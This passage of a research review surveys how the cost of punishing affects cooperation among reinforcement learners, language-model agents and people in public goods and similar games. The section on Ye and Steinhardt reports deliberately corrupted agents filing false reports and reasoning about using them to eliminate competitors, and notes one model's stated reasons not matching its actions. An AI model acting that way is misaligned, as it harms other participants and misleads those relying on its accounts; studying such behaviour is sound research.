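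Exploration also makes early results misleading. Köster and colleagues found that their agents first learned to stop punishing unmarked agents, and learned this fastest in runs with no taboo, where punishing anyone reduced their reward. Some populations with a single taboo later relapsed into frequent misdirected punishment. Researchers should therefore follow several populations throughout training and test the trained agents with exploration switched off. They should run training separately for each fee, since an agent that can't observe the fee won't respond if it changes after training. They could then compare agents trained with different fees in the same recorded situations, so that differences in the amount of free-riding don't affect the comparison.

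Whether a learner keeps punishing a target depends on how the target responds as well as how badly it behaved. Tang and colleagues design their agents to become less likely to punish a target if its defections have not fallen after earlier punishment. This saves fees, but the agents also punish the most persistent free-riders less. Because those free-riders are proper targets, the share of punishment that is misdirected could rise even if the agents never become harsher towards contributors.

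Designers can also give learners an added reward for punishing. Tang and colleagues tested a method like this in the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coins and harm each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Both agents ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins. If the added reward is the same for every target, raising the fee for punishing has no effect on such agents until the fee exceeds the reward, and then they stop punishing entirely.

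## What happens when reinforcement learners must pay to punish?

A punisher pays the fee at once but benefits only later, if the target reforms. A simple learner can give up punishing after paying a single fee.

### Why punishment disappears before it can work

In the running example, a contributor pays 5 tokens to take 15 from a free-rider. Suppose the contributor is a Q-learner, which keeps an estimate of each action's value and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The estimates for punishing and not punishing both start at zero, and after each round the learner moves the estimate for the action it took a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. The first punishment costs 5 tokens, so the estimate for punishing drops to −0.5, below the estimate for not punishing. From then on the learner punishes only when it explores. If it explores in 10% of rounds, picking either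 action with equal probability, it punishes in 5% of rounds.

Punishment this rare doesn't change the free-rider's behaviour. If three contributors each punish 5% of the time, the free-rider loses an average of 2.25 tokens a round in fines but gains 12 by free-riding. Each contributor would have to punish in about 27% of rounds to make contributing the better choice. The free-rider therefore keeps free-riding, and the contributors never see punishment work.

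If the free-rider starts contributing anyway, each of the others gets 8 more tokens a round, including those who never paid a fee to punish. By then the others rarely punish, so the learning procedure mostly credits the extra tokens to not punishing. Early exploration adds to the problem because random fines hit contributors as often as free-riders.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes and colleagues gave agents in Harvest an internal penalty for earning less than others, which led those agents to fine the ones that took too many apples. When the researchers delayed the penalty so that it no longer coincided with the overharvesting, the agents did not learn to police effectively.

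*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) comes close to isolating the effect of making agents pay to punish. Five agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. Each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round, agents decide whether to punish, knowing what both players did. When an agent punishes, the punisher loses 10 and the target loses 3. If the target defected, the punisher also receives a payment of 7 in one version and 12 in the other. Punishing a defector therefore costs the punisher a net 3 in the first version and earns a net 2 in the second.

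When punishing cost the punisher 3 units, no population learned to punish or cooperate. When punishing earned the punisher 2 units, every population converged to cooperation. Defectors lost 3 units per punishment in both versions, so the fine was large enough to deter defection if agents imposed it. The difference in outcomes came from the 5-unit change in the punisher's payoff.

In some of these populations, agents could also benefit later from punishing. They chose partners by reputation, and punishing a defector raised an agent's reputation twice as much as cooperating did. A good reputation could bring more games with cooperative partners, but this wasn't enough to make up for a net cost of 3.

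In the version with the net cost, all remaining punishment eventually fell on defectors, but only because there were no cooperators left to punish.

### When a rule does the punishing

Researchers can avoid this problem by not letting the learner decide whether to punish. *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), a paper on public goods games in which agents interact with their neighbours, notes that most work on punishment in deep reinforcement learning still uses punishment rules set from outside. Agents can't learn to stop punishing under such a rule, but they can learn to avoid whatever behaviour makes them pay the fee.

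*Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, by Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, models ten thousand Q-learners on a square grid, each playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. In each round, a cooperator has a 20% chance of punishing all its defecting neighbours, and it pays a fee for each one it fines. Defectors never punish. Without punishment, about 47% of agents cooperate. When the fee is 0.4, fines of 0.60 to 0.62 reduce cooperation to almost nothing, while fines of 0.63 to 0.65 lead to a high level of cooperation after an early dip.

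Weak punishment at a high fee is thus worse than none. A cooperator surrounded by four defectors pays an average of 0.2 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.32 a round in fees, and can stop paying only by defecting. When the fee is low, cooperation rises smoothly with the fine.

At some higher fees, the outcome depends on chance and history. With a fine of 1 and a fee of 0.525, the same settings led to widespread cooperation in one run and almost complete defection in another, depending on whether clusters of cooperators survived the early decline. When Zhao and colleagues gradually raised the fee from 0 to 1 and then lowered it, the level of cooperation at the same fee differed on the way up and on the way down. A designer who sets the fee too high may therefore have to cut it well below its earlier level to get cooperation back. The model can't show whether a fee improves targeting, because only defectors are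 punished.

### Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

Tang and colleagues also use a formula to decide when agents punish, but it depends on what each agent has learned about the others. Their method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, first trains a defection predictor for each agent. This network takes as input the agent's observations and the actions of all agents except one target, and it assigns the highest probability to the target's most harmful actions. A bonus for spreading probability over several actions keeps the network from settling on one too early. Once the predictor has converged, they freeze it and train the agent's own behaviour.

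The agent may punish an action only if the predictor gives that action more than an equal share of the probability. The action with the highest probability incurs the full fine, and the punisher pays the full fee. For less harmful actions, the fine and fee are both reduced to a fraction of the full amount. In a public goods game that allowed partial contributions, the fraction was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 for a tenth of the endowment, 0.70 for a fifth and 0 for all of it.

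A second part of the formula saves fees when punishment isn't working. The agent divides time into windows and records how often the target defects in each. A window counts as a failure if defections did not fall from the previous window, or stayed close to their long-run average, unless they were already very rare. The probability of punishing a defection is then

p = 1 − (failed windows / past windows)

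The first two windows count as successes by default, and the first is left out of the calculation. If the target always defects, the probability is 1 in the third window, 1/2 in the fourth and 1/10 in the twelfth. Over those ten windows, the agent punishes about 29% as often as it would without the rule. Old failures still count, so a target that ignored punishment for a long time before responding to it would still be less likely to be punished.

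Tang and colleagues tried every combination of fee and fine from 0 to 1.4, in steps of 0.1, in a public goods game with five players, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3. They calculated that contributing should be profitable whenever the fine is above 0.1, whatever the fee. In the experiment, agents cooperated fully at every fee when the fine was 0.3 or more. At a fine of 0.2, they did so only when the fee was 0.4 or less.

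With a fine of 0.3 and a fee of 1.4, a punisher pays almost five times as much as the target loses. Full cooperation at that price is weak evidence that learners would choose to punish, because the formula determines whether they do, and their learned policy controls only their actions in the game. The fee cancels out of Tang and colleagues' calculation, so the calculation can't explain why a high fee prevented cooperation at a fine of 0.2.

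Tang and colleagues suggest that the fine was too weak a deterrent and that the high fee made cooperation harder to learn. The size of the payments makes this plausible. At a fine of 0.2, an agent gains 0.4 a round by contributing. If the other four free-ride, it pays 1.6 in fees at a fee of 0.4, and 5.6 at a fee of 1.4. Because these payments vary with what the others do, they can easily obscure a gain of 0.4. A fine of 0.3 doubles the gain to 0.8.

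The rule that saves fees may be another cause. Contributing is more profitable than free-riding only if the others punish free-riding with a probability above 0.1 divided by the fine, which is one half at a fine of 0.2 and one third at a fine of 0.3. If high fees slow down learning, more windows count as failures and the probability of punishment falls. At the lower fine, a smaller drop makes free-riding more profitable again. Repeating the grid with the rule switched off would show whether this happened.

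### Is aim more important than thrift?

Tang and colleagues also tested the method in four simulated games, then removed one part of it at a time. In one version they replaced the trained predictor with a randomly initialised network. In another they kept the predictor but fixed the probability of punishing a defection at 1. The table gives the group's total reward in each game.

| Game | Full method | Random predictor | No fee-saving rule |
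|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

In the snowdrift game, four agents can clear piles of snow. Each cleared pile gives every agent 6 points and takes 4 from the agent that cleared it, for a total gain of 20. The full method's score is equivalent to clearing about six piles, while the score with a random predictor is equivalent to clearing fewer than two.

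Punishing the right actions clearly mattered, but a random network may also change how often agents punish, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of punishing the wrong actions from that of punishing too much. It also doesn't show how accurate a predictor has to be, which would require testing several predictors of intermediate quality.

The last column is weak evidence that thrift doesn't matter, because its scores are calculated before fees and fines and so omit the savings the rule is meant to produce. There was also little to save, because agents trained together soon learned to avoid fines. Thrift is useful mainly against opponents that don't respond to punishment. When Tang and colleagues matched their agents with opponents that always defected or acted at random, agents without the rule kept punishing often, while those with it cut back.

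In each of the four games, the fee for punishing equals the fine, so the games don't test different ratios of fee to fine. Tang and colleagues set the fine, which is between 0.4 and 2.1 units, to cancel out what an agent could gain by defecting.

Results from one of the comparison methods suggest that the fee isn't the only obstacle. Each agent had a separate network for choosing whom to punish, trained on the group's reward from the game, which leaves out fees. These agents still failed to cooperate in all four games. Even when the fee is left out of what a learner tries to maximise, the learner still has to work out which punishments will eventually change the others' behaviour.

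### When punishing pays

A designer can also make punishment profitable. In one version of Dasgupta and Musolesi's game, punishing a defector earns 2 but punishing a cooperator still costs 10, so an agent that punishes regardless of what its targets did profits only if more than five in six of them are defectors.

When agents could punish only their own partners, they often punished cooperators early in training, which discouraged cooperation. After about 140 of the 2,000 episodes, they began to learn that punishing defectors was profitable, and there were plenty of defectors to punish. Cooperation rose rapidly around episode 350. By episode 475, punishment had become rare because few defectors were left to punish. About 10% of agents kept defecting. In populations that couldn't choose their partners, free-riding repeatedly increased until punishment reduced it.

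Agents that could punish players in other pairs cooperated more, but they never stopped punishing cooperators, even though doing so carried a heavy penalty. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so fast that these agents saw too few examples of profitable punishment to learn whom to punish. Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most but earned the least, because each interaction gave agents twice as many chances to make mistakes that reduced their rewards.

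In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien remove the fee for punishing and give the fine to the punisher. Their Q-learners meet in random pairs. Each chooses to cooperate or defect and, at the same time, can name one of these actions to penalise. If its partner took the named action, the partner pays it the fine. An agent that names the wrong action loses nothing. In a public goods game with up to 128 agents, cooperation rose above 90%, whereas without penalties it remained low and unstable.

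Many of the fines still went to cooperators. In groups of 64 with a fine of 160, about 50 agents settled on cooperating and penalising defection, about 10 cooperated and penalised cooperation, and about 4 defected and penalised cooperation. With random pairing, this works out to about 13 fines on cooperators and 3 on defectors per round, so roughly 80% of fines were misdirected.

Fining cooperators doesn't remove the incentive to cooperate, because a defector has a 79% chance of being fined each round, compared with about 22% for a cooperator. The share of fines that fall on cooperators is high mainly because so few defectors remain. But these fines are still undeserved, and a designer who looked only at the cooperation rate would miss them.

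It is also unclear how long the arrangement would last. Once nearly everyone cooperates, an agent can collect fines from more than nine in ten partners by penalising cooperation, but from only about one in sixteen by penalising defection. Agents that keep learning should therefore switch to penalising cooperation. Schmid and colleagues reduce exploration almost to zero by the end of training, so the agents may have stopped trying the more profitable choice.

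In Tang and colleagues' tests, this method earned less than a standard learner in the snowdrift, stag hunt and foraging games. They attribute the low scores to agents pursuing the rewards for punishment at the expense of rewards from the game. The baseline whose agents ended up punishing every action in the Coin Game had a similar problem. It rewards punishment that matches the group's consensus, and in a group of two, each agent's own habits make up half of that consensus. If both agents punish often enough, punishment can match the consensus and be rewarded whatever the target does.

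### Giving agents a motive to punish

Designers can also give agents a motive to punish particular targets, as Hughes and colleagues did with envy. With the settings that worked best, an envious agent in a group of five loses 1.25 units of internal reward per step for each unit by which another agent's recent earnings exceed its own. If one agent is 4 apples ahead, the envious agent loses 5 units per step. A fine of 50 wipes out the lead at once, so the punisher immediately gains more than the fee of 1.

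A single envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing in Harvest, though this took heavy fines, as noted earlier. Envy made no such difference in Clean Up. Hughes and colleagues point out that a fine can discourage an agent from taking an apple but does not directly make cleaning the river more attractive. An agent fined in the apple field can respond in many ways besides going to the river.

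Envy is also an imperfect guide to who deserves punishment. In Harvest, the agent with the highest recent earnings may have taken too many apples, or may have found a rich patch and harvested it carefully. Hughes and colleagues measure the group's reward, apple consumption and sustainability, but these measures don't show how often the envious agent fined a careful harvester.

Vinitsky and colleagues do measure who is punished. Their agents, described earlier, gain reward for punishing in line with the group. In Allelopathic Harvest, these agents zapped about as often as standard learners, and in the two-pollution version of Clean Up they zapped more. The group's reward rose in both games, so the improvement can't have come from less punishment.

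In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent's colour shows which kind of berry it last planted, and grey usually means that it has been eating without planting. Vinitsky and colleagues compared how likely agents of each colour were to be zapped. Rewarding agents for approved zaps and charging them for others increased the risk for grey agents, and for agents planting the second most common colour, relative to those planting the most common one. This comes closer to curbing bad punishment than anything the fees in this section achieved, but the result can't be credited to the charge alone because the agents also received a reward.

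In one variation, Vinitsky and colleagues came close to testing how the size of the penalty affects punishment. They set both values to 0.9 in the two-pollution game, which cut the penalty for a disapproved zap by more than half but barely changed the reward for an approved one. The group's reward fell slightly but stayed above that of standard learners. Vinitsky and colleagues don't report a breakdown of targets for this variation, so agents may or may not have zapped more cooperators under the smaller penalty.

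Agents can learn a bad consensus. In experiments by Vinitsky and colleagues, some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent preferred. The researchers also had to freeze the agents' predictions of group approval partway through training, because otherwise the group's reward rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that agents exploring at random kept zapping cooperators, so the others learned that the group disapproved of cooperation.

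### Budgets for gifts

No published study appears to have capped how much reinforcement learners may punish one another in Clean Up, Melting Pot or a similar environment. Mahmoud and colleagues' simulation, described earlier, gave simple learners a punishment budget, but its rules made misdirected punishment impossible. The closest test in an environment like Harvest concerns rewards. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) gave ten agents a beam that sends one unit of reward to whoever is in range, split equally if several agents are hit. A second beam removes an agent from the game for 25 steps, and agents can fire it without penalty.

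Lupu and Precup compared three ways to limit gifts. Agents either could give any number of gifts but gave up 1 unit of reward for each, had a free budget of 40 gifts per 1,000-step episode, or started with no budget and earned one free gift for every two apples they collected. Both budgets were expiring, because unused gifts were worth nothing to the giver.

Only the agents that paid for gifts avoided a collapse in the apple supply. Agents with either budget overharvested between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500, as did agents without gifts. These groups all eventually recovered, but the agents that paid for gifts reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier.

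In all three versions, agents eventually almost stopped giving, so the improvement didn't come from learning to win cooperation with gifts. Lupu and Precup think that losing reward for giving helped mainly by teaching agents to aim. Early in training, exploration makes agents give at random, and those that lose reward for gifts do so only when somebody is in range. They can avoid the loss by using their other beam to remove whoever is in front of them. Both beams have the same range, so these agents learned early how far they could shoot, and could use that skill once apples became scarce. While the other groups were overharvesting, they fired only about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, but hit their targets more reliably.

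The agents that trained with priced gifts may also have learned some restraint. Lupu and Precup disabled both beams and tested saved copies of the agents, and this group overharvested less for part of training. Lupu and Precup believe the agents had used gifts to encourage one another to hold back.

A free budget gives the learner much less information. The giver's reward is the same whether or not the gift reaches anyone, and once the budget is empty, the beam does nothing even if somebody is in range. An agent that chooses at random among ten actions would use up its 40 gifts in about 400 steps, long before the end of the episode.

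An expiring punishment budget could cause the same difficulty. No fee would discourage learners from punishing, but they would also have no immediate reason to save punishments for free-riders. With a fee charged only for hits, as in Hughes and colleagues' games, an agent could at least learn straight away that it had hit somebody. But Lupu and Precup's result can't establish how a punishment budget would work, because fines and gifts have opposite effects on the recipient, and the skill that helped their agents was removing rivals from the game.

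*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) reuses the priced gifts and the fixed budget, again for rewards only. In *Stochastic Games with Minimally Bounded Action Costs* (2024), two players learn when to act, and each may act only a fixed number of times. Each player tracks its remaining budget, so it can learn to save actions for when they are most useful. The same approach could train agents under a punishment cap.

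## How do language-model agents use a limited sanctioning allowance?

Researchers have given language models a limited number of tokens to use for punishing one another. Nobody appears to have tried such a limit with reinforcement learners in Clean Up or Melting Pot. None of the experiments below includes a leading model from late 2026, so the results may not apply to current systems.

A single early fee can deter a reinforcement learner from punishing, while a language model is given information about the fee in its prompt. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, don't change during the game, so it can adapt only through the record of earlier rounds that the experimenter includes in the prompt.

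The wording of the prompt can therefore matter as much as the fee. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tells each player that its sole objective is to maximise its own score over the game, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their models no goal. The same fee should discourage punishment more in a model told to maximise its score.

### Twenty tokens for reward or punishment

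Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their games between January and March 2025, with seven agents playing for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group with sanctions or a group without. Members of the group with sanctions had the savable budget described earlier, with 20 tokens for rewards at 1:1 or punishment at 3:1. Agents in the other group also ended the round with the 20 extra tokens, so joining the group with sanctions brought no extra income. The researchers renumbered the agents every round so that agents could not take revenge on a particular punisher later.

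Every model rewarded more than it punished. People in the experiment that inspired the design did the opposite, with 1.66 punishments for every reward.

The paper doesn't give the share of the allowance that agents spent, but their average payoffs allow an estimate. A reward moves one token from one agent to another, so it leaves the average unchanged. A punishment token destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. If agents contribute c tokens on average and spend x on punishment, their average payoff is

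40 + 0.6c − 4x

Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, which would have earned it 51.2 a round without punishment. It earned 46.8, so x was about 1.1. The last column of the table divides x by the share of agents that joined the group with sanctions, because only those agents could punish.

| Model | Average contribution | Joined group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Estimated punishment tokens per member, out of 20 |
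|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | Under 0.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 3.8 |

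The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The estimates are rough, partly because the paper's per-round and cumulative payoffs are slightly inconsistent. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from single runs. Even so, agents seem to have used less than a fifth of the allowance on punishment on average, so the cap can't have restrained it much.

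Rewards may have used far more of the allowance than punishment did. If the ratios in the table count tokens, Llama agents each gave about 18 tokens a round as rewards, and DeepSeek-V3 agents about 15. An agent loses little by giving this much when the others do the same, because it gets back roughly what it gives. One o1-preview agent reported receiving 19 reward tokens in one round. Since rewards and punishments came from the same 20 tokens, a smaller allowance might have reduced rewards long before it affected punishment.

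Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues don't break punishment down by target, so we don't know how much of it was misdirected. GPT-4o-mini is the most puzzling case. Its members spent about three tokens a round on punishment, although no agent ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer and 83% of contributions were 15 or more. Some targets may have given less than their punisher, which would make that punishment prosocial, but none were outright free-riders.

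The reasoning models differed more in what they contributed than in how they punished. Agents running o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time and those running o1-preview did so 51% of the time, but those running o3-mini at medium effort never did. One o3-mini agent contributed exactly 10 tokens in all 15 rounds, as did the others it played with.

Punishment could also drive agents away, and a free-rider that can leave doesn't have to start contributing, however large the punishers' allowance is. One o1-mini agent joined the group with sanctions in the first round, contributed 10 tokens, and ended with about −10.7 after the others punished it. It moved to the other group, contributed nothing, and later cited the loss as a reason to stay there.

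The agents' stated reasons suggest that they thought less about payoffs when sanctioning than when making other decisions. The researchers had GPT-4o classify these reasons. Among the models whose cooperation grew, agents cited maximising payoffs in 94% of explanations for choosing a group and 85% of those for contributions, but in only 21% of those for sanctions. They cited moral considerations in 35% of explanations for sanctions and 1% of those for contributions. Agents' explanations don't always match their behaviour. For example, one o1-preview agent explained why it would contribute 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

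### When a punishment stage lowers contributions

Teo (June 2026) capped how much a model could punish each target but set no separate allowance for punishment. Four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model played for ten rounds, and each could assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the other three. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three, so a player could spend up to 30 tokens a round. The table compares final contributions with and without punishment, and gives the slope of punishment against the target's contribution (positive if high contributors were punished more).

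| Parameters | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Change | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

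Contributions fell at every model size. In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised final contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. The models had less room to improve, because without punishment they were still contributing 8 to 16 tokens in the last round. The 7-billion-parameter model could have gained at most 4.4 tokens. But the limited room doesn't explain why contributions fell.

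Punishing high contributors might explain some of the fall in contributions. With the 7-billion-parameter model, a player who contributed ten tokens more than another received about 5.4 more units of punishment. But contributions fell most with the 3-billion-parameter model, where punishment was almost unrelated to how much a player contributed. They also fell slightly with the 32-billion-parameter model, which mostly punished low contributors.

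Another possible explanation is that the models may not have known they were being punished. Teo prints the prompts word for word, and the ones that ask for a contribution don't mention punishment. The example of a later round lists past contributions and the player's own earnings, with no separate entry for fines. If the games with punishment used the same format, a model that lost tokens to punishment would have seen low earnings without learning why, and would have had little reason to contribute more.

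The models hardly retaliated, perhaps because they had no record of earlier punishment. The correlation between receiving punishment and dealing it in the next round was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size. Teo argues models that punish high contributors do so from the start. This fits the 1.5-billion-parameter model discussed earlier and the 14-billion-parameter model, whose slope was 1.04 in the first round. It doesn't fit the 7-billion-parameter model, whose slope was −0.54 in the first round and 0.54 over the whole game.

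Teo also repeated the game at four sizes with different names for the sanction: "deduction" (the word used for the contributions in the table), "fee", "points" and "punishment". No name consistently produced the highest or lowest contributions. Teo concludes that the sanction's cost, not the word's connotations, lowered contributions. But the cost was the same in every version, so the test can't show that it was responsible.

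The differences between names were also large. The 14-billion-parameter model ended at 5.9 tokens with "points" and 10.7 with "punishment", a larger difference than between playing with and without sanctions. With "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model ended at 16.0, slightly above its result without punishment. The fall in contributions may therefore depend on the prompt.

Teo treats the slopes as a secondary finding that needs replication, because they changed direction between sizes and shifted substantially with the wording. The program counted unreadable answers as zero, so Teo considers the recorded amounts of punishment a lower bound, but expects little effect on the slopes and correlations. The paper does not report the average amount of punishment, so it is unclear how close the models came to the cap.

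### Do models respond to the price?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the price of punishment for two models, Llama and o1-mini, with one run per price. In the first version, each token spent on punishment removed one token from the punished player, and in the second, each punishment cost three tokens and removed three. Llama contributed an average of 18.8 tokens in the first version and 18.5 in the second, close to its average of 18.7 at the usual price. The o1-mini model averaged 6.1 and 3.3, compared with 5.4 at the usual price.

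The fine-to-fee ratio is 1:1 and the allowance is 20 tokens in both versions, but when each punishment costs three tokens, the allowance pays for only six. None of the studies in this section varies the size of the punishment budget, and the three-token fee is the closest any of them comes to tightening a cap.

The researchers report contributions at each price, but not how much agents punished. In a separate run, they described the same game as a community project and called the group with sanctions "accountable". The share of o1-mini's contributions that were 5 tokens or fewer fell from 69% to 46%, compared with 67% and 82% at the two new prices. Single runs can't establish the size of either effect, but changing the game's description may matter as much as changing the price.

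*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on price, using a different game. An observer watched one player divide 30 points with another. The observer had 10 points and could pay between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. If the divider kept 20 points, the ratio of points removed to points paid fell from 20:1 at a price of 1 to about 2.2:1 at a price of 9. The players were anonymous and met only once, so the observer had nothing to gain from reforming anyone.

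People punished less as the cost of punishing rose. The language models punished more often than people and were generally less sensitive to the cost. The reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to it than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3.5 even punished more as the cost rose.

The models also made little distinction between small and large offences. Their punishment jumped when the split changed from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed about as high as the split became more unequal. In terms of the earlier model, their v seems to be low when the divider is fair and above most of the prices when the divider is even slightly unfair. A fee would then do little to reduce or ration punishment. A cap would reduce it, but an agent that treats all offences alike might use up its budget on trivial ones. It is an open question whether models behave this way in a public goods game, because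 there they must also consider their own contributions and future rounds.

Small changes to the prompt affected punishment here too. When Liu and colleagues asked models to rate their emotions before deciding, the models punished more and the price affected their decisions less. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), 64.8% of agents punished a selfish player when others could see their decision, compared with 48.9% in private, although the fee was the same. In Teo's game, the prompt stated that targets would not know who had punished them, which may have discouraged punishment.

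Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used almost the same punishment task in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* and report that models do take the price into account. They also asked models about their willingness to do things such as volunteer or recycle. Adding economic incentives to the prompt had mixed effects, while describing institutional rules or penalties increased willingness more consistently. These were stated intentions to help, not decisions to punish, but they suggest that a rule about whom to punish might influence a model more than a fee would.

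Many other experiments keep the cost of punishing fixed. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), for example, punishing always costs 6 points and removes 30. These experiments can show which models punish, but not whether a higher cost would stop them.

### Simulated societies with costly punishment

In some simulated societies, the fee for punishing affects which strategies spread. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) simulated eight Llama-3-70B agents eating out in groups of four and splitting the bill. Ordering the expensive meal counted as free-riding. The prompt assigned each agent a strategy, such as always cooperating and punishing free-riders, or free-riding until someone punished it. "Moralists" also punished agents that failed to punish.

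After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and might copy the other's strategy. The probability of copying was

1 / (1 + e^−(other's payoff − own payoff))

If a punisher pays 1 to take 3 from a free-rider, the free-rider ends up 2 behind, not counting the meal, and has an 88% chance of copying the punisher. If the punisher takes 6 instead, the free-rider ends up 5 behind and the chance rises to over 99%. But a punisher that has paid 1 has a 73% chance of copying an otherwise equal agent that never punishes, so second-order free-riding can spread unless moralists punish it.

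Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tested two starting mixtures of strategies. When the prompt gave no fee or fine, the strategy of free-riding until punished took over in both. When the fine was three or six times the fee, strategies that punish displaced it. Each combination of mixture and prompt had only one run, and the fee was always 1 when stated. The agents reliably followed their assigned strategies, so these runs show how a formula for copying strategies responds to payoffs, not whether a model would choose to pay the fee.

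In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let the models choose whom to punish. Ten villagers fished in a shared lake, and in each round a villager could punish one other or nobody, a budget of one punishment that expired if unused. The prompt stated the penalty and the punisher's cost. The paper does not give separate values for the language-model runs, but if they used its defaults, the penalty was 10 and the punisher's cost was 0.

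When fish stocks recovered quickly, villages of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted nearly the full 50 rounds, while those of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o agents lasted about 30. Punishment may have had little to do with this difference. Gupta and colleagues tested how removing voting and social learning affected the language-model villages, but they didn't test removing punishment. They did remove punishment in a simulation with rule-based agents, and cooperation then declined rapidly.

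Models may not choose peer punishment when they write the rules. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules in three environments, including a public goods game with punishment at a 3:1 ratio. In 30 runs, they never proposed that agents pay to punish one another. They often proposed penalties, but for an overseer or the simulation software to impose. Rules that emerged from an evolutionary process did include costly peer punishment.

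### Charging for false accusations

The fees described so far are the same whether or not the target deserves punishment. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested a penalty that applies only to false accusations. Their agents competed to market products, answer users' requests or catch fish, and could report one another for breaking rules. Half the agents were "bad", meaning that the researchers had either trained them on unrelated harmful material, such as insecure code, or prompted them to win whatever the consequences. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-Next-80B.

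At first, reporting was free and any report removed its target from the game. In the marketing and chatbot games, agents trained on harmful material made many false reports, and reports removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Some of the bad agents reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors, although their training had not taught them to misuse reports.

Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model check each report. In one version, called Backfire, the system removed any reporter whose accusation failed the check. They scored each system by how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing the others, with 1 meaning no better than chance. Backfire scored higher than checking alone in nine of twelve settings. But in the chatbot game with agents trained on harmful material, it scored 0.72, compared with 1.89 for checking alone. Backfire punished an honest mistake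 as severely as deliberate abuse, and the checker could also be wrong.

Another version reduced an agent's influence instead of removing it. Each agent had a reliability score of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where v is the number of its reports that passed the check, f is the number that failed, and k sets the severity of the penalty. New agents start at 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. If k is 3, one failed report lowers the score to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6, so the agent needs more and more support from others before its accusations count.

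The system works somewhat like a punishment budget that shrinks when an agent misuses it. Agents that report accurately keep their influence, whereas an ordinary cap limits them as much as abusers. The system came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. Unlike a plain fee or cap, it needs a checker that can judge whether an accusation is true.

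## When punishment costs people more, does cooperation survive?

Economists have varied the price of punishment for people much more systematically than computer scientists have for learning agents. In their experiments, people punish less when it costs more. Cooperation tends to fade when a token spent on punishment takes only one token from the target, and to grow when it takes three or four. Very cheap punishment can make almost everyone cooperate and still leave them poorer than if nobody had contributed. These results describe only people, since a learning agent may punish for quite different reasons.

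### How much less punishment people buy

Anderson and Putterman put participants in groups of three. Each person received ten experimental dollars a round, and every dollar contributed returned 60 cents to each member. Each participant faced five prices for punishing, which came from one of three sets. The sets ranged from $0 to $1.20, from $0 to $0.30, and from $0.30 to $0.70. The table shows how much people took from each of the other members at four of the prices. The last column multiplies that amount by the price.

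| Price of taking one dollar | Fine-to-fee ratio | Dollars taken per member | Spending per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 20:1 | 1.95 | $0.10 |
| $0.10 | 10:1 | 1.62 | $0.16 |
| $0.60 | 1.7:1 | 0.49 | $0.29 |
| $1.20 | 0.8:1 | 0.38 | $0.46 |

From the first row to the last, the price rises 24-fold and punishment falls by about 80%, so people spent more than four times as much on punishment at the highest price as at 5 cents.

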